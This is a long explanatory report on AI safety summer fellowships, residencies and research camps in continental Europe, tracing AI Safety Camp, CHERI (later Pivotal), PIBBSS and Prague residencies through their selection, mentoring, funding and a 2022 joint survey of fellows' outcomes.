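# Summer research fellowships and residencies for AI safety in continental Europe

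## What a summer research fellowship or residency is

A summer research fellowship in AI safety is a programme of two or three months in which a small group of people, mostly students and early-career researchers, each work on a research project with advice from someone more experienced. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical work on the systems and work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions around them. The organisers usually pay a stipend, and often travel and housing, so that participants can work full time. A residency is less structured. The hosts offer a place to work alongside others for some weeks or months, and the residents bring their own projects.

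Much of the case for these programmes is geographical. AI safety researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a physics student in Bern or Brno may know no one who works on the subject. A summer programme lets such a student try the field without moving abroad or starting a doctorate before knowing whether the work suits them. Since 2018 a few small organisations have run such programmes in continental Europe, chiefly in Switzerland and the Czech Republic. Most of their organisers and funders came from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited money and time.

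### From the call to the last day

A programme first issues a public call for applications, usually some months before the start date. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) closed its 2023 call on 16 April for a fellowship that began on 3 July. Organisers worry that good people will not apply. CHERI, which renamed itself Pivotal in 2024, offered $100 that year to anyone who recommended someone it accepted, and had raised the reward to $1,000 by 2026. Because Pivotal accepts only about 3% of applicants, the reward is probably meant to reach strong candidates who would not otherwise apply, rather than to increase the number of applications.

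Selection takes two or more rounds. In 2023, CHERI set a few short tasks, which it expected to take an hour to an hour and a half, and then held a 20-minute interview. Pivotal's 2026 process has a main form, a further section for each mentor the applicant names, a short video interview, a work task from the mentor, and a personal interview. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship that brings scholars from other sciences into AI safety, asks for a CV and a personal statement and then holds three rounds of interviews. Tobias H, who posts Pivotal's calls for applications, estimates that many AI safety programmes accept between 1 and 5% of applicants.

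Each fellow needs a mentor, an experienced researcher who advises on the project. In 2024 Pivotal chose its fellows first, based on a preliminary research proposal, and its staff then helped them improve the proposal and find a mentor. In its call for summer 2025, *Applications Open*, Pivotal listed the mentors first, and applicants applied to one or more of them. The organisers' reason was that a project is well scoped from the first day if a mentor has already thought it through. The drawback, presumably, is that an applicant with an unusual idea has to find a listed mentor who likes it. PIBBSS matches fellows with mentors during the interviews, where applicants and interviewers develop the proposal together, so applicants don't need a finished project to apply.

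Many programmes start by bringing their fellows together for a few days. PIBBSS opens with a retreat, after which its fellows share an office. Pay varies with the city. PIBBSS offers $3,000 a month and free accommodation in Cape Town, where its current fellows are working. Its parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), offered $4,000 a month and help with housing for the London edition in summer 2026.

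During the weeks that follow, a Pivotal fellow has a weekly one-to-one meeting with the mentor and another with a research manager, a staff member who helps fellows plan, get past obstacles and think about their careers but doesn't direct the research. The mentor often works elsewhere. When Pivotal moved the fellowship to London, its organisers wrote that access to mentors had not been a large concern, because they expected most of those conversations to happen online wherever the fellows were. A programme far from the hubs can likewise have mentors in Berkeley or Oxford meet fellows by video call, but the fellows' daily company has to come from their own cohort and whoever else shares the office.

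The programme usually ends with a symposium where fellows present their work. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) held one on 5 September 2022 and put most of the talks on YouTube. It withheld some, partly because they contained information that could help someone do harm. Fellows may write up their work as a paper, a policy brief or a series of blog posts.

Eight or ten weeks is short for research, so organisers have added time at the end. Pivotal offers strong projects up to six more months of funding, mentoring and desk space, and it accepted about 90% of extension requests in the cohort before its summer 2026 edition. At that rate, the nine-week fellowship is the first stage of a longer programme for many fellows. Pivotal's newest call, for a cohort that starts on 18 January 2027, offers more than 15 weeks from the outset.

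### Fellowships, residencies, camps and bootcamps

In this report, a fellow is someone a programme accepts for a fixed period of supported research, usually with a mentor and a stipend. A resident is someone a programme hosts for some weeks or months to work on their own project, with or without a mentor.

Epistea, a Prague organisation, designed its 2023 residency for teams of three to five people. Each team would spend ten weeks in Epistea's house, Fixed Point, working on a project it had proposed or picked from a list. Residents had to work on the project for at least 20 hours a week, so they could keep a part-time job, and their team had to show a finished output or a milestone at the end. Epistea promised office space, lunch, help with moving to Prague and some mentoring, as well as pay if it could raise the money.

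A research camp puts strangers into teams for a short project. At AI Safety Camp, the longest-running example, teams worked online from January to April 2026 on projects the organisers had selected beforehand. The ideas come from project leads, who have some research experience. According to the camp's invitation to project leads, they turn an idea into a plan with the organisers' help, choose their team members from the applicants and guide the work. They therefore do much of what a mentor does in a fellowship, but as members of the team.

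A bootcamp teaches skills through a set course, such as exercises in training and examining neural networks. Participants may also leave with a small practice project. Someone who cannot yet do the technical work may need a bootcamp before the other formats are of much use.

Organisers use these labels loosely. Epistea once called its residency a fellowship and described it as similar to PIBBSS but on a different subject. The label is a less reliable guide to a programme than who chooses the project, who advises on it and who pays the rent.

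### Research or careers

All the research formats aim both to produce useful work and to turn participants into researchers who will stay in the field. Organisers seldom have to say which aim comes first. CERI said in a footnote to its list of symposium talks that its fellowship was more about training aspiring researchers, to make their later careers more useful, than about the direct effect of what they wrote that summer.

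The priority changes what counts as success. If the aim is research, success depends on whether the work is correct and new, and whether other researchers build on it or officials use it. If the aim is careers, a mediocre report may not matter at all, and the evidence is what the fellows are doing years later. The programme's effect is the difference between that outcome and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. A doctoral student who was going to join an AI safety team anyway adds very little to this effect by spending a summer in Geneva first, even though they strengthen the list of alumni. The effect is much larger for someone who had never considered the field and moves into it, even if they produce nothing during the summer.

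The two aims favour different applicants. A programme that wants good papers should take people who can already write them, and PIBBSS does look for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers or people with similar experience. A programme that wants to change fellows' careers has reason to take a chance on beginners. In 2024 Pivotal said it was particularly keen on applicants with little experience and a deep interest in the subject. The aims also favour different projects. Fellows will probably write a better paper in nine weeks if their mentor frames the question, but finding it themselves gives them practice at what is arguably the harder part of research.

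The figures that organisers most often publish do not settle either matter. Fellows tend to rate these programmes highly. Pivotal reported an average quality rating of 8.8 out of 10 in 2026, but added that such scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact. Lists of where alumni now work are better evidence. PIBBSS has more than 73 alumni and names Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford among their destinations. This shows that some fellows go on to such places, but not what share do, or how many would have got there without the fellowship. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help with the second question, and with acceptance rates of a few per cent, there are many such applicants.

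### Who pays

None of these programmes charges enough in fees to cover its costs, so nearly all depend on a few donors. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for the first editions of both CHERI and PIBBSS. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and specialised in small, early grants, often to individuals or to projects with no track record. By EA Funds' count, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. In August 2026 its managers decided to close it. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that many other funders had entered AI safety since 2017, that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that the unusual grants they liked best caused legal difficulty for the host charity. About three quarters of the remaining money, roughly $2.8 million, goes to existing applicants and similar projects.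 The rest is a seed grant for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder of the field and still is under its new name, Coefficient Giving, which it announced on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Research fellowships and support for people changing careers fall under its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund, which has given more than $400 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies partly on estimates, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, against roughly $3 million from the LTFF, which mattered despite its size because it would fund first attempts.

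The third funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Each evaluator estimates, for every applicant, how much good each further dollar would do. Tallinn sets, in similar terms, how far he wants to defer to each evaluator. A program uses these inputs to propose grants, which Tallinn can then adjust. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $200,000 for AI Safety Camp and $1,014,000 for PIBBSS. All but $20,000 of the PIBBSS sum was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give. The fund expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds in 2026.

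A grant needs a legal recipient, and a small summer programme may not be a legal entity. It can instead use a fiscal sponsor, a registered organisation that receives and administers the money on its behalf. AI Safety Camp's 2025 grant, for example, went to a sponsor named Ashgro. Epistea, in Prague, offered fiscal sponsorship to projects in the EU, along with staff and practical help. In 2023 it had no long-term funder and relied on project grants and on overhead fees from other projects, which it admitted was "not ideal". If a sponsor runs short of money, the projects that rely on it are also at risk.

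### Why AI was often one subject among several

Several of these programmes had "existential risk" in their names, and AI was only part of what they covered. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers any risk of severe harm worldwide, such as from AI, a pandemic or nuclear war. Effective altruists had come to group these dangers together because they thought each could do enormous harm and few people worked on any of them, and their donors funded work on them under one heading. A general programme also suited students who had not settled on a subject. It probably also made it easier for a new group in a small country to find enough mentors and applicants, since it could draw on several fields.

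In 2022, CERI invited applications from all aspiring researchers, including undergraduates, and AI was one of its tracks. At its closing symposium, one fellow spoke on how neural networks generalise in surprising ways, two on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and others on nuclear risk and extreme climate change. The Prague residencies covered a different mix of topics, much of it rationality and epistemics, the study of how people come to hold accurate beliefs.

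AI has since displaced much of the other research. Thirteen of Pivotal's 15 fellows in 2024 worked on AI, and two worked on biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks. The ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge for early 2027 has three tracks, all on AI. The LTFF's successor will likewise fund work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. Pivotal still covers biosecurity, but since August 2026 it has done so through a separate fellowship.

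The table gives the main programmes with a continental European history, as they stood in December 2026.

| Programme | Years | Place | Length | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Since 2018 | First in person in Europe, now online | 3 months in 2026 | Running; 11th edition ended in April 2026 |
| CHERI fellowship | 2021–2023 | Switzerland (Geneva in 2023) | 8 weeks in 2023 | Continues in London as the Pivotal fellowship |
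| Pivotal fellowship | Since 2024 | London | 9 weeks; over 15 from January 2027 | Running |
| PIBBSS fellowship | Since 2022 | Varies; partly Prague in 2023, London in summer 2026 | About 3 months | Running; in Cape Town until February 2027 |
| Prague Fall Season and its residencies | 2022 and 2023 | Prague | 10-week residency in 2023 | Last edition in 2023 |

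## 2018 to 2021: the first research camps and the first Swiss summer programme

AI Safety Camp began because Linda Linsefors wanted other AI safety researchers to work with. In November 2017 she went to an effective altruism conference in London to look for an arrangement that would also help others in her position. She left with a rough plan to rent a venue somewhere and invite people to try doing research together. A handful of volunteers joined her, most of whom she had met at the conference or through a Facebook group.

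*AI Safety Research Camp* proposed a camp for about 20 researchers in teams of three to five. One argument for it was that people unsure about research could try it without committing to a master's degree or a doctorate. The plan was to hold a small trial in Gran Canaria in April 2018 and a full camp that summer, but the trial became the full camp after more than 30 people applied, most of them with strong applications. The organisers had booked a flat for 12, so they took over a whole hostel in Las Palmas instead and lost three months of planning time. Gran Canaria belongs to Spain but lies off north-west Africa, so the first camp on the European mainland was the second one, near Prague.

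### How the camps worked

The camp was for people who already thought AI safety was important. The organisers did not want to spend it persuading researchers from neighbouring fields. They provided no teachers, and team members were supposed to make up for the gaps in each other's knowledge.

Applicants were interviewed by video call. Those who passed listed the topics they wanted to work on, and in a series of group calls they formed five teams around the most popular ideas. The ideas covered four areas: machine learning safety, policy and strategy, human values, and agent foundations, which is the theoretical study of how a system that pursues goals reasons and decides. Applicants needed a team to get a place, so those who had passed the interview still did not know whether they were going. In their report on the camp, the organisers admitted that they had never settled whether to choose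 the people, the teams or the topics first, and had tried to choose all three at once.

The teams then prepared online for about six weeks, so that nobody would have to spend the camp reading papers. Some wrote research proposals and got comments from senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans. Many other senior researchers were slow to reply, and the organisers found no good solution. If they wrote to advisors before the teams had topics, they would be asking people who specialised in something else, but if they waited, the replies might come too late. The teams had to approach advisors themselves. Pivotal's later practice of listing mentors before anyone applies avoids this problem.

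In Las Palmas the teams worked for ten days, with a day and a half off. They presented their ideas on the fourth day and their results on the tenth. In between, the organisers ran sessions for teams that were stuck. In some of these, people talked through their research problems in pairs. A few participants found these surprisingly useful, but the sessions took up working hours, and the organisers recommended that future camps make them optional and hold them in the evening.

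The organisers had two goals for the following year: three draft papers that other researchers considered promising, and three participants with funding or a research job in the field. They met the second goal in less than a month, apparently because the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed to fund the team studying bounded rationality (decision-making with limited time and computing power). This was a good result for a volunteer-run event, but it reflected one donor's decision about one team, and money to continue a camp project is weaker evidence of a research career than a job. Another team was writing a paper. At least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more said they felt more motivated or confident about research. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came, so the camp itself probably had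 little effect on careers.

### Prague and Madrid

Most of the organisers were exhausted afterwards and did not want to run another camp soon. Some participants took over, together with the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which was already organising a summer school on AI safety in Prague that August. The first team passed on its unspent money, a little over €2,100. The second camp took place at Louti, near Prague, from 4 to 14 October 2018. AI Safety Camp had advertised it as free to attend, with seven weeks of online preparation beforehand.

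Twenty-one of the 27 participants filled in AI Safety Camp's feedback form. They rated the ten days of research 4.48 out of 5 and the location 4.86, despite several complaints about flies. The preparation phase got only 3.33, and the way topics were generated got 3.19, a full point less than in Gran Canaria. One participant complained that many proposals described an interesting area without a question to answer, and wanted the organisers to require one before anyone picked a team. Another ended up in a team of people whose preferences hadn't matched anyone else's. Help from senior researchers was uneven. One team got detailed comments from three advisors, while a participant whose interview had led them to expect more such support was disappointed. Most of those who answered thought four was the ideal team size, but the camp had ten teams for 27 people.

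The organisers planned to hold the third camp at a Blackpool hotel that gave researchers free accommodation, but instead held it in Madrid from 26 April to 5 May 2019. They later called it probably their least well-organised edition, and an experienced researcher judged it "on the edge of fundable". Participants still rated it 4.46 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.75 and 4.76 for the first two camps, which is another reason to distrust such ratings.

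The table gives AI Safety Camp's own figures up to 2022. Its count for Gran Canaria differs by one or two people from the count in the organisers' earlier report.

| Dates | Place | Applicants | Participants | Teams | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–22 April 2018 | Las Palmas, Gran Canaria | 31 | 20 | 5 | €579 |
| 4–14 October 2018 | Louti, near Prague | 57 | 27 | 10 | €547 |
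| 26 April–5 May 2019 | Madrid | 69 | 28 | 9 | €750 |
| 1–10 May 2020 | Online, instead of Toronto | 36 | 24 | 6 | $465 |
| 23 January–30 May 2021 | Online | 39 | 22 | 12 | $463 |
| 15 January–5 June 2022 | Online | 229 | 45 | 13 | $67, without stipends |
| 9–18 October 2022 | Louti, near Prague | By invitation | 11 | – | About $2,000, without stipends |

### Why the camp went online and mostly stayed there

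The fourth camp was going to be the first in North America. AI Safety Camp invited applications for Toronto in early May 2020, with room and board paid by the LTFF. The organisers ran it by video call instead, almost certainly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In the same month, the pandemic also forced *Web-TAISU* (2020), a related AI safety meeting planned for Blackpool, to move online.

The organisers had budgeted about $40,000 for Toronto, but meeting online reduced their spending to about $11,000. The remainder paid for the whole 2021 camp without new fundraising. Without a venue to rent, they could also spread the work over four or five months instead of ten days. The 2022 online camp had twice as many participants as the one before and cost about $3,000 to run.

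The organisers returned to Louti once, in October 2022, with 11 invited researchers. The event cost about $2,000 per person, roughly 30 times as much as the online camp earlier that year. It would have cost more if the organisers had paid the stipends they had promised, but they did not because of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. The difference in cost probably explains why they kept to the online format. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that by 2024 two staff were running a camp for 159 people.

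Participants seem to have got to know one another less well at the online camps. In 2020, they rated their likelihood of asking a teammate for help at 4.33 out of 5, and of asking someone from another team at 3.28. The second rating then fell with every online camp, to 2.5 in 2023. The organisers had not asked this question at the in-person camps, and the later camps were larger, so distance may not be the only cause. But someone who spends four months on calls with the same three people will probably not meet many others. Students with no AI safety researchers nearby may attend largely to meet people outside their team.

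### A summer programme for Swiss students

By the spring of 2021, continental Europe had not had an in-person AI Safety Camp for two years. Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva, the city's effective altruism group, was planning a longer and broader programme that would give undergraduate and graduate students in Switzerland stipends and experienced advisors for six weeks of research on global catastrophic risks. The programme was part of CHERI, a new project of Effective Altruism Switzerland that aimed to get students, researchers and professors working on such risks.

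The LTFF gave Nederlof $34,064 for up to ten students. If she filled every place, that was about $3,400 per student, or $570 a week. The grant may not have been the whole budget. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), it would "help to provide" stipends, and $570 a week is not much in Switzerland if it also has to cover staff and events. The Gran Canaria camp had cost about €400 per person per week, with volunteer organisers and everyone in a hostel.

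Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager for the fund that round, assessed the application. He thought the grant was fairly safe in some ways and fairly risky in others. EA Geneva had run in-person events before without notable problems, and ten students seemed a manageable number. He was also encouraged by a summer programme with similar goals at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford. He thought it had been quite good but too small, and it was not running in 2021, so another programme would be more useful than usual.

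The Oxford precedent is the weakest part of this case. FHI was a research institute where summer students could spend time around professional researchers in the field, whereas EA Geneva was a community group. If those researchers made the Oxford summer good, there was little reason to expect the same from a new programme without them.

Gooen warned that nobody had run this programme before and that the planning was at an early stage. Some advisors had agreed to take part, but Nederlof needed more, and Gooen used the published assessment to ask suitable readers to get in touch. Gooen was even less certain about the students. Stanford and other places ran similar programmes open to applicants worldwide, so Nederlof needed promising students in Switzerland who were not going to one of those instead, and Gooen did not know how many there were. Adam Gleave, another of the fund's managers, had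 a similar worry about funding doctorates. He wrote in the same report that the best candidates can usually find money elsewhere, so the fund tends to hear from those whom other funders have turned down.

Gooen also observed that EA Geneva had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, but that they typically then left the city, largely because the organisations working on it were elsewhere. He mentioned this as background and did not count it against the grant. If the programme is meant to bring more people into the field, a student who starts in Geneva and finds a job in Oxford is a success, though a loss to anyone trying to build a research community in Switzerland.

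He did not expect much from the research, because summer projects like this often did not seem directly useful to him, though they could hint at better work to come. He hoped to learn from seeing which students took part and what they produced, and thought it could be "terrific" if groups in other cities could copy the programme. By that reasoning, $34,064 was a modest amount to spend on an experiment, as long as someone recorded the results.

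### From Swiss students to a wider pool

The programme soon became less Swiss than it was when Gooen assessed it. Under CHERI's published rules, anyone at a Swiss university and Swiss students abroad were eligible, including people starting or finishing their studies that year. It seems to have later accepted applicants from elsewhere in Europe, including the UK, apparently because worldwide demand for summer places in 2021 was higher than the organisers had expected.

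Some of that demand came from other programmes, which had run out of room and referred students to CHERI. CHERI told four of them that it could take them but might not be able to pay them. The LTFF then gave Effective Altruism Switzerland another $11,094 for their stipends, retreat costs and the extra working hours, or about $2,770 per student. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, explained the decision in *July 2021*, a report she wrote with Habryka and colleagues. Since FHI had cancelled its programme, she thought there might not be enough places that summer for students who could become very strong researchers. She was unsure how good CHERI's programme was, because it was so new, but believed that some students would benefit simply from having some structure for their research. She also feared that paying only some of the students would make the cohort unhealthy.

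Bergal's standard was low. She argued only that these four students would be better off with some structure to their summer than with none, not that CHERI would teach them well. That may have been enough to justify spending $11,094.

The two grants could pay for at most 14 students. The fund did not report how many took part or who advised them. Although the July report came out well behind schedule, it includes Bergal's reasons for the second grant but nothing on how the summer went. An essay on ambiguity aversion and existential risk, which Benedikt Schmidt posted in September 2021, may have come out of the programme. It appears on the EA Forum's page for *Pivotal Research*, but this does not confirm that Schmidt was a fellow.

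Gooen's worry about advisors is therefore hard to check. The programme did go ahead, since Pivotal counts its 2024 fellowship as the fourth, and CHERI ran it again in 2022 for eight weeks instead of six. Nederlof must have found enough advisors to start, but that doesn't show how experienced they were or how much time they gave.

His doubt about the supply of strong Swiss students was never properly tested, because CHERI stopped recruiting only from Switzerland. The four referrals support his view that the field could use another summer programme. They are weaker evidence of the students' quality, because the other programmes thought them worth referring but had presumably offered their own places to people they rated higher. The money probably made the most difference for these four, since the programmes that referred them had no room.

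Gooen's remark about people leaving Geneva has held up well. In 2024 CHERI, by then called Pivotal, moved the fellowship itself to London.

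## 2022: the Swiss fellowship compared with Stanford's and Cambridge's

CHERI's second fellowship ran from 4 July to 28 August 2022. Its 21 fellows each received CHF 6,000, then worth about $6,000, and spent most of the eight weeks apart. CHERI paid for them to meet for the opening week and the closing weekend, and planned two optional coworking events in between. A few fellows were also arranging to stay together. The organisers wanted to find out whether meeting for part of the summer gives most of the benefit of spending all of it together.

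Two larger fellowships ran that summer, one hosted by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) in Berkeley and the other by CERI in Cambridge. Like CHERI, both paid people to work with a mentor on AI, biosecurity, nuclear war or climate change. The three also had almost the same name, which CERI's founder, Nandini Shiralkar, called "just very confusing" in *Announcing ERA* (2022). That December, the post introduced a new organisation and name for the Cambridge fellowship, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA).

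### How the three chose their fellows

| | CHERI | Stanford | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2022 | 4 July–28 August | 13 June–19 August | 4 July–9 September |
| Applications | About 80 | About 325 | About 650 |
| Fellows | 21 | 33 | 24 |
| Fellows as a share of applications | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| Stipend | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) | $7,500 | £5,600 (about $7,060) |
| Where fellows worked | Apart, except for the first week and last weekend | 12 in Berkeley, 21 remotely | Together in Cambridge |
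| First round | A one-page project or five possible research questions | Short written answers, no project | Essay questions taking about two hours |
| Second round | Interview, plus a reasoning questionnaire with a small essay | Interview | Interview |

The percentages probably exaggerate how much more selective Cambridge was. It spent about £500 on LinkedIn and Facebook advertising, which may have attracted many people with little chance of a place. Some strong students also presumably applied to two or three of the programmes. Still, Cambridge had eight times as many applicants for its 24 places as CHERI had for its 21.

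At two hours each, Cambridge's 650 applicants spent about 1,300 hours on the essays, or 54 hours for every place. Rina, a reader of *Announcing ERA*, suggested a shorter first round. Rina knew people who had spent more than five hours on such applications and were frustrated to hear nothing about what was missing. Moritz von Knebel, a 2022 Cambridge fellow, replied that having to turn a vague idea into a proposal would have been worth the time even without a place, though he admitted that he might be biased. Shiralkar added that several applicants had learned something about existential risk from the form. That may be true, but applicants who got nothing out of it had little reason to write in. A shorter first round would have saved the least suitable applicants time, and Cambridge could still have set the long essay for the rest.

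The three programmes paid similar weekly stipends, about $750 at CHERI and Stanford and a little over $700 at Cambridge, which also provided food and a room in a college. CHERI had planned to pay much less but raised its stipend to match the others. All but two of the fellows who commented on their pay were happy with it, and many said it was more than they needed.

Cambridge and Stanford had much more funding than CHERI started with. According to the EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative*, Open Philanthropy had given nearly $750,000 for the Cambridge fellowship by July 2022. The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* puts Open Philanthropy's support for Stanford's initiative at over $1.5 million, though that initiative also ran a university course and speaker events. The LTFF's two grants for CHERI's first summer totaled about $45,000.

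### How they found mentors

Cambridge chose its fellows before finding them mentors. The staff member responsible for each subject helped fellows develop their ideas and then looked for suitable mentors, so that every fellow would have one before the programme began. CERI promised weekly mentoring, and its *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship* offered researchers £40 an hour. Those who signed up would get a list of fellows with similar interests and could say whom they wanted to advise. An hour a week for ten weeks would have cost £400 per mentor, a small amount compared with a £5,600 stipend.

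This seems to have worked. *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022) lists talks on 19 projects, with 25 mentors, none of whom appears more than once. Cambridge also had the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) nearby, an advantage that CHERI could not easily copy. CSER describes three of the projects its researchers and affiliates advised on: screening orders for synthetic DNA, AI in state surveillance, and machine learning in nuclear command systems.

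At Stanford, the managers for each subject also did the matching, but their methods varied a lot from fellow to fellow. CHERI's team matched its fellows according to the fellows' preferences and the people the team already knew. Fellows whose topics none of those people covered presumably depended on the organisers' willingness to contact people they didn't know.

### The joint survey

The idea of surveying all three cohorts came out of a conversation between Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's founder, and L Rudolf L at an effective altruism conference in London. Representatives of the three programmes listed hypotheses they wanted to test and agreed on the questions. Fellows would fill in questionnaires at the start, middle and end of the summer. L Rudolf L analysed the answers and posted the results on 26 September 2022, according to the EA Forum's page for *Pivotal Research*. L Rudolf L had helped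 to design Cambridge's application process but had not been involved in running its fellowship day to day.

The survey was meant to take advantage of a natural experiment, in which three organisations ran similar programmes with some differences. But the programmes differed in nearly everything at once. Cambridge had more applicants than CHERI, a longer programme, a research centre nearby and fellows who lived together, so if its fellows were happier, there is no way to tell from the survey which of these was the reason.

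Getting answers was also hard, even though each programme set aside time for the questionnaires. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one, 50 answered the last and only 20 answered all three.

The organisers wanted candid answers and feared that a fellow's programme, subject and gender together would often identify them, so they asked for these details only in the last questionnaire. To connect the three sets of answers, each fellow made up a code from personal information and had to reproduce it each time. An answer from June or July could be linked to CHERI only if the fellow also completed the final questionnaire and reproduced the code correctly.

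L Rudolf L could match only 29 of the 50 final questionnaires to one from the middle of the summer, and 25 to one from the start. Twice, two fellows produced the same code, so four sets of answers had to be discarded. Sixty-eight people form 2,278 possible pairs, so about two clashes would be expected if the recipe could produce only about 1,100 equally likely codes.

Codes of this kind have a mixed record. *CANDIDATE* (Sandnes, 2021) describes a study of 745 people in which such codes linked 75.2% of the records, left 22.1% unmatched and matched 2.7% to the wrong person. *The Airman's Edge Project*, a paper on preventing suicide in the military, cites match rates of up to 92.7%. The fellowship survey's 25 out of 50 is not directly comparable, because some of the unmatched people had never filled in the first questionnaire, and the organisers could not tell them apart from those who had forgotten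 their code.

This weakens every before-and-after claim in the survey. The groups who answered at the start and at the end only overlap, so the average can move, or stay still, because different fellows answered. Following individuals avoids that problem but leaves at most 25 fellows, or about eight per programme if they were evenly spread. Some of these may also be false matches. If one fellow answered only the first questionnaire and another with the same code answered only the last, they would look like a single person who had changed their mind.

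### Fellows had mostly made up their minds

Fellows estimated in the questionnaires how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. Their average estimate was about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise.

This is one of the survey's more believable results, because the likely biases should have pushed the number up. Fellows who had a good summer are probably more willing to fill in a final questionnaire, and anyone who has just accepted several thousand dollars from an organisation hoping to recruit them has some reason to sound keen. An average of 0.8 leaves little room for a rise, as L Rudolf L pointed out, so the programmes may have strengthened some fellows' commitment in ways this question couldn't measure. But they can't have persuaded many fellows to enter the field if most already intended to.

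The fellowships may still have changed what fellows did that summer. When asked what they would have done without a place, fellows most often mentioned an unrelated internship, independent research or study, something outside their careers, or a job in effective altruism that didn't involve existential risk. If their guesses were right, the fellowships gave many of them some weeks of supervised research they would otherwise have missed. The answers don't show whether this made fellows better at their later jobs or got them there sooner. L Rudolf L regretted not asking about career plans again at the end.

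Fellows' views about which risks were greatest may have shifted a little. They ranked AI first at both the start and the end, while climate change fell in the rankings. The respondents weren't all the same both times, so some of the fall could reflect who answered.

### CHERI's newcomers

CHERI's fellows were, on average, about one standard deviation less committed than the fellows at Stanford and Cambridge. They also changed more over the summer. Four of them significantly lowered their estimates of how likely they were to work on existential risk, and the biggest increase in any programme was also at CHERI.

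L Rudolf L suggested that CHERI might have had too few applicants to find 21 highly committed ones, or that the other programmes had given more weight to commitment. Nederlof replied that the difference was partly deliberate. CHERI had chosen some fellows because they knew less about existential risk and effective altruism, and saw them as high-risk, high-reward candidates. Someone already committed was more likely to get a similar place elsewhere, so accepting them would make less difference. Most of the applicants who were new to the subject had come through Swiss university newsletters.

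Her reasoning makes sense, and because she knew how CHERI had made its choices, it explains the lower starting point better than the survey can. But it doesn't show that the approach worked. People who are unsure about a career can move a long way in either direction, while people who start at 0.9 can hardly go up. A less committed group would therefore probably show larger swings even if CHERI's programme was no more persuasive than the others. There were also perhaps only eight CHERI fellows whose answers could be linked, too few to tell whether gains or losses were more common among newcomers in general.

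The four falls weren't necessarily failures either, since one purpose of such a summer is to let people find out whether the work suits them. They would be failures if bad mentoring or disorganisation had put the fellows off, but the survey didn't ask why people changed their minds.

A fellowship on existential risk that another group ran in Chicago that summer gives some support to Nederlof's approach. It advertised only to University of Chicago students, and about two thirds of its fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Its organiser reported that those who had not known about existential risk came to see work on it as much more important, and that many now intended to do some. The size of the change is doubtful, because the group used its own questionnaire and the fellows had just spent a summer with people who cared about their answers. But a programme can only introduce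 a subject to people who don't already know it, and Cambridge's long essay probably put off many of them.

### Did the fellows learn to do research?

Fellows said that learning to do research was among the most valuable parts of the programmes, along with meeting people and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs. They rated the skill they gained at 5.7 on average, on a scale where 5 meant what they would expect to gain from an academic internship of the same length. On average, they felt no more comfortable taking on a large research project than they had at the start. Many felt slightly more comfortable, but a few felt much less comfortable.

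A reader asked how both results could be true, and suggested that perhaps most fellows had been comfortable with research to begin with. L Rudolf L thought this possible but offered two other explanations. Fellows might have become better at research while also learning how hard it is, in which case comfort is a poor measure of skill. Or they might not have improved much but wanted to believe they had, in which case the score of 5.7 might mainly reflect their low opinion of academic internships, which some of them had perhaps never done.

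A control question in the survey gives the second explanation some support. Fellows rated how comfortable they would be with starting an organisation or running a major event, which the programmes weren't designed to teach. In all three programmes, comfort with such projects rose more than comfort with research. Fellows had started out less comfortable with these projects, so they had more room to improve, but the result still suggests that a small gain in confidence over a summer may have little to do with the research.

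Students' confidence in their research has risen in other programmes. *Comparing undergraduate research experiences before, during, and after the COVID-19 quarantine* followed three cohorts of students in a four-week US programme, most of them from groups underrepresented in science. Their confidence scores rose between the first day and the last in every cohort. The existential-risk fellows were probably more confident to begin with, so the contrast is weak evidence of which programme taught more.

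L Rudolf L and the reader agreed that someone other than the fellows should judge their progress, and that asking the mentors would be the easiest start. That seems right, although a mentor who has met a fellow eight or ten times may also want to believe that the meetings helped. Outsiders could provide better evidence by comparing a proposal from before the programme with one from after it, without knowing which was which. Until someone does that, the score of 5.7 is little more than a sign that the fellows were satisfied.

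Fellows' enjoyment ratings, which averaged between 8 and 9 out of 10, are no better a guide. One Cambridge fellow reported losing 200 hours to organisational problems and rated their gain in research skill at 1 out of 10, but still rated their enjoyment at 7.

### Mentors, teams and whose idea it was

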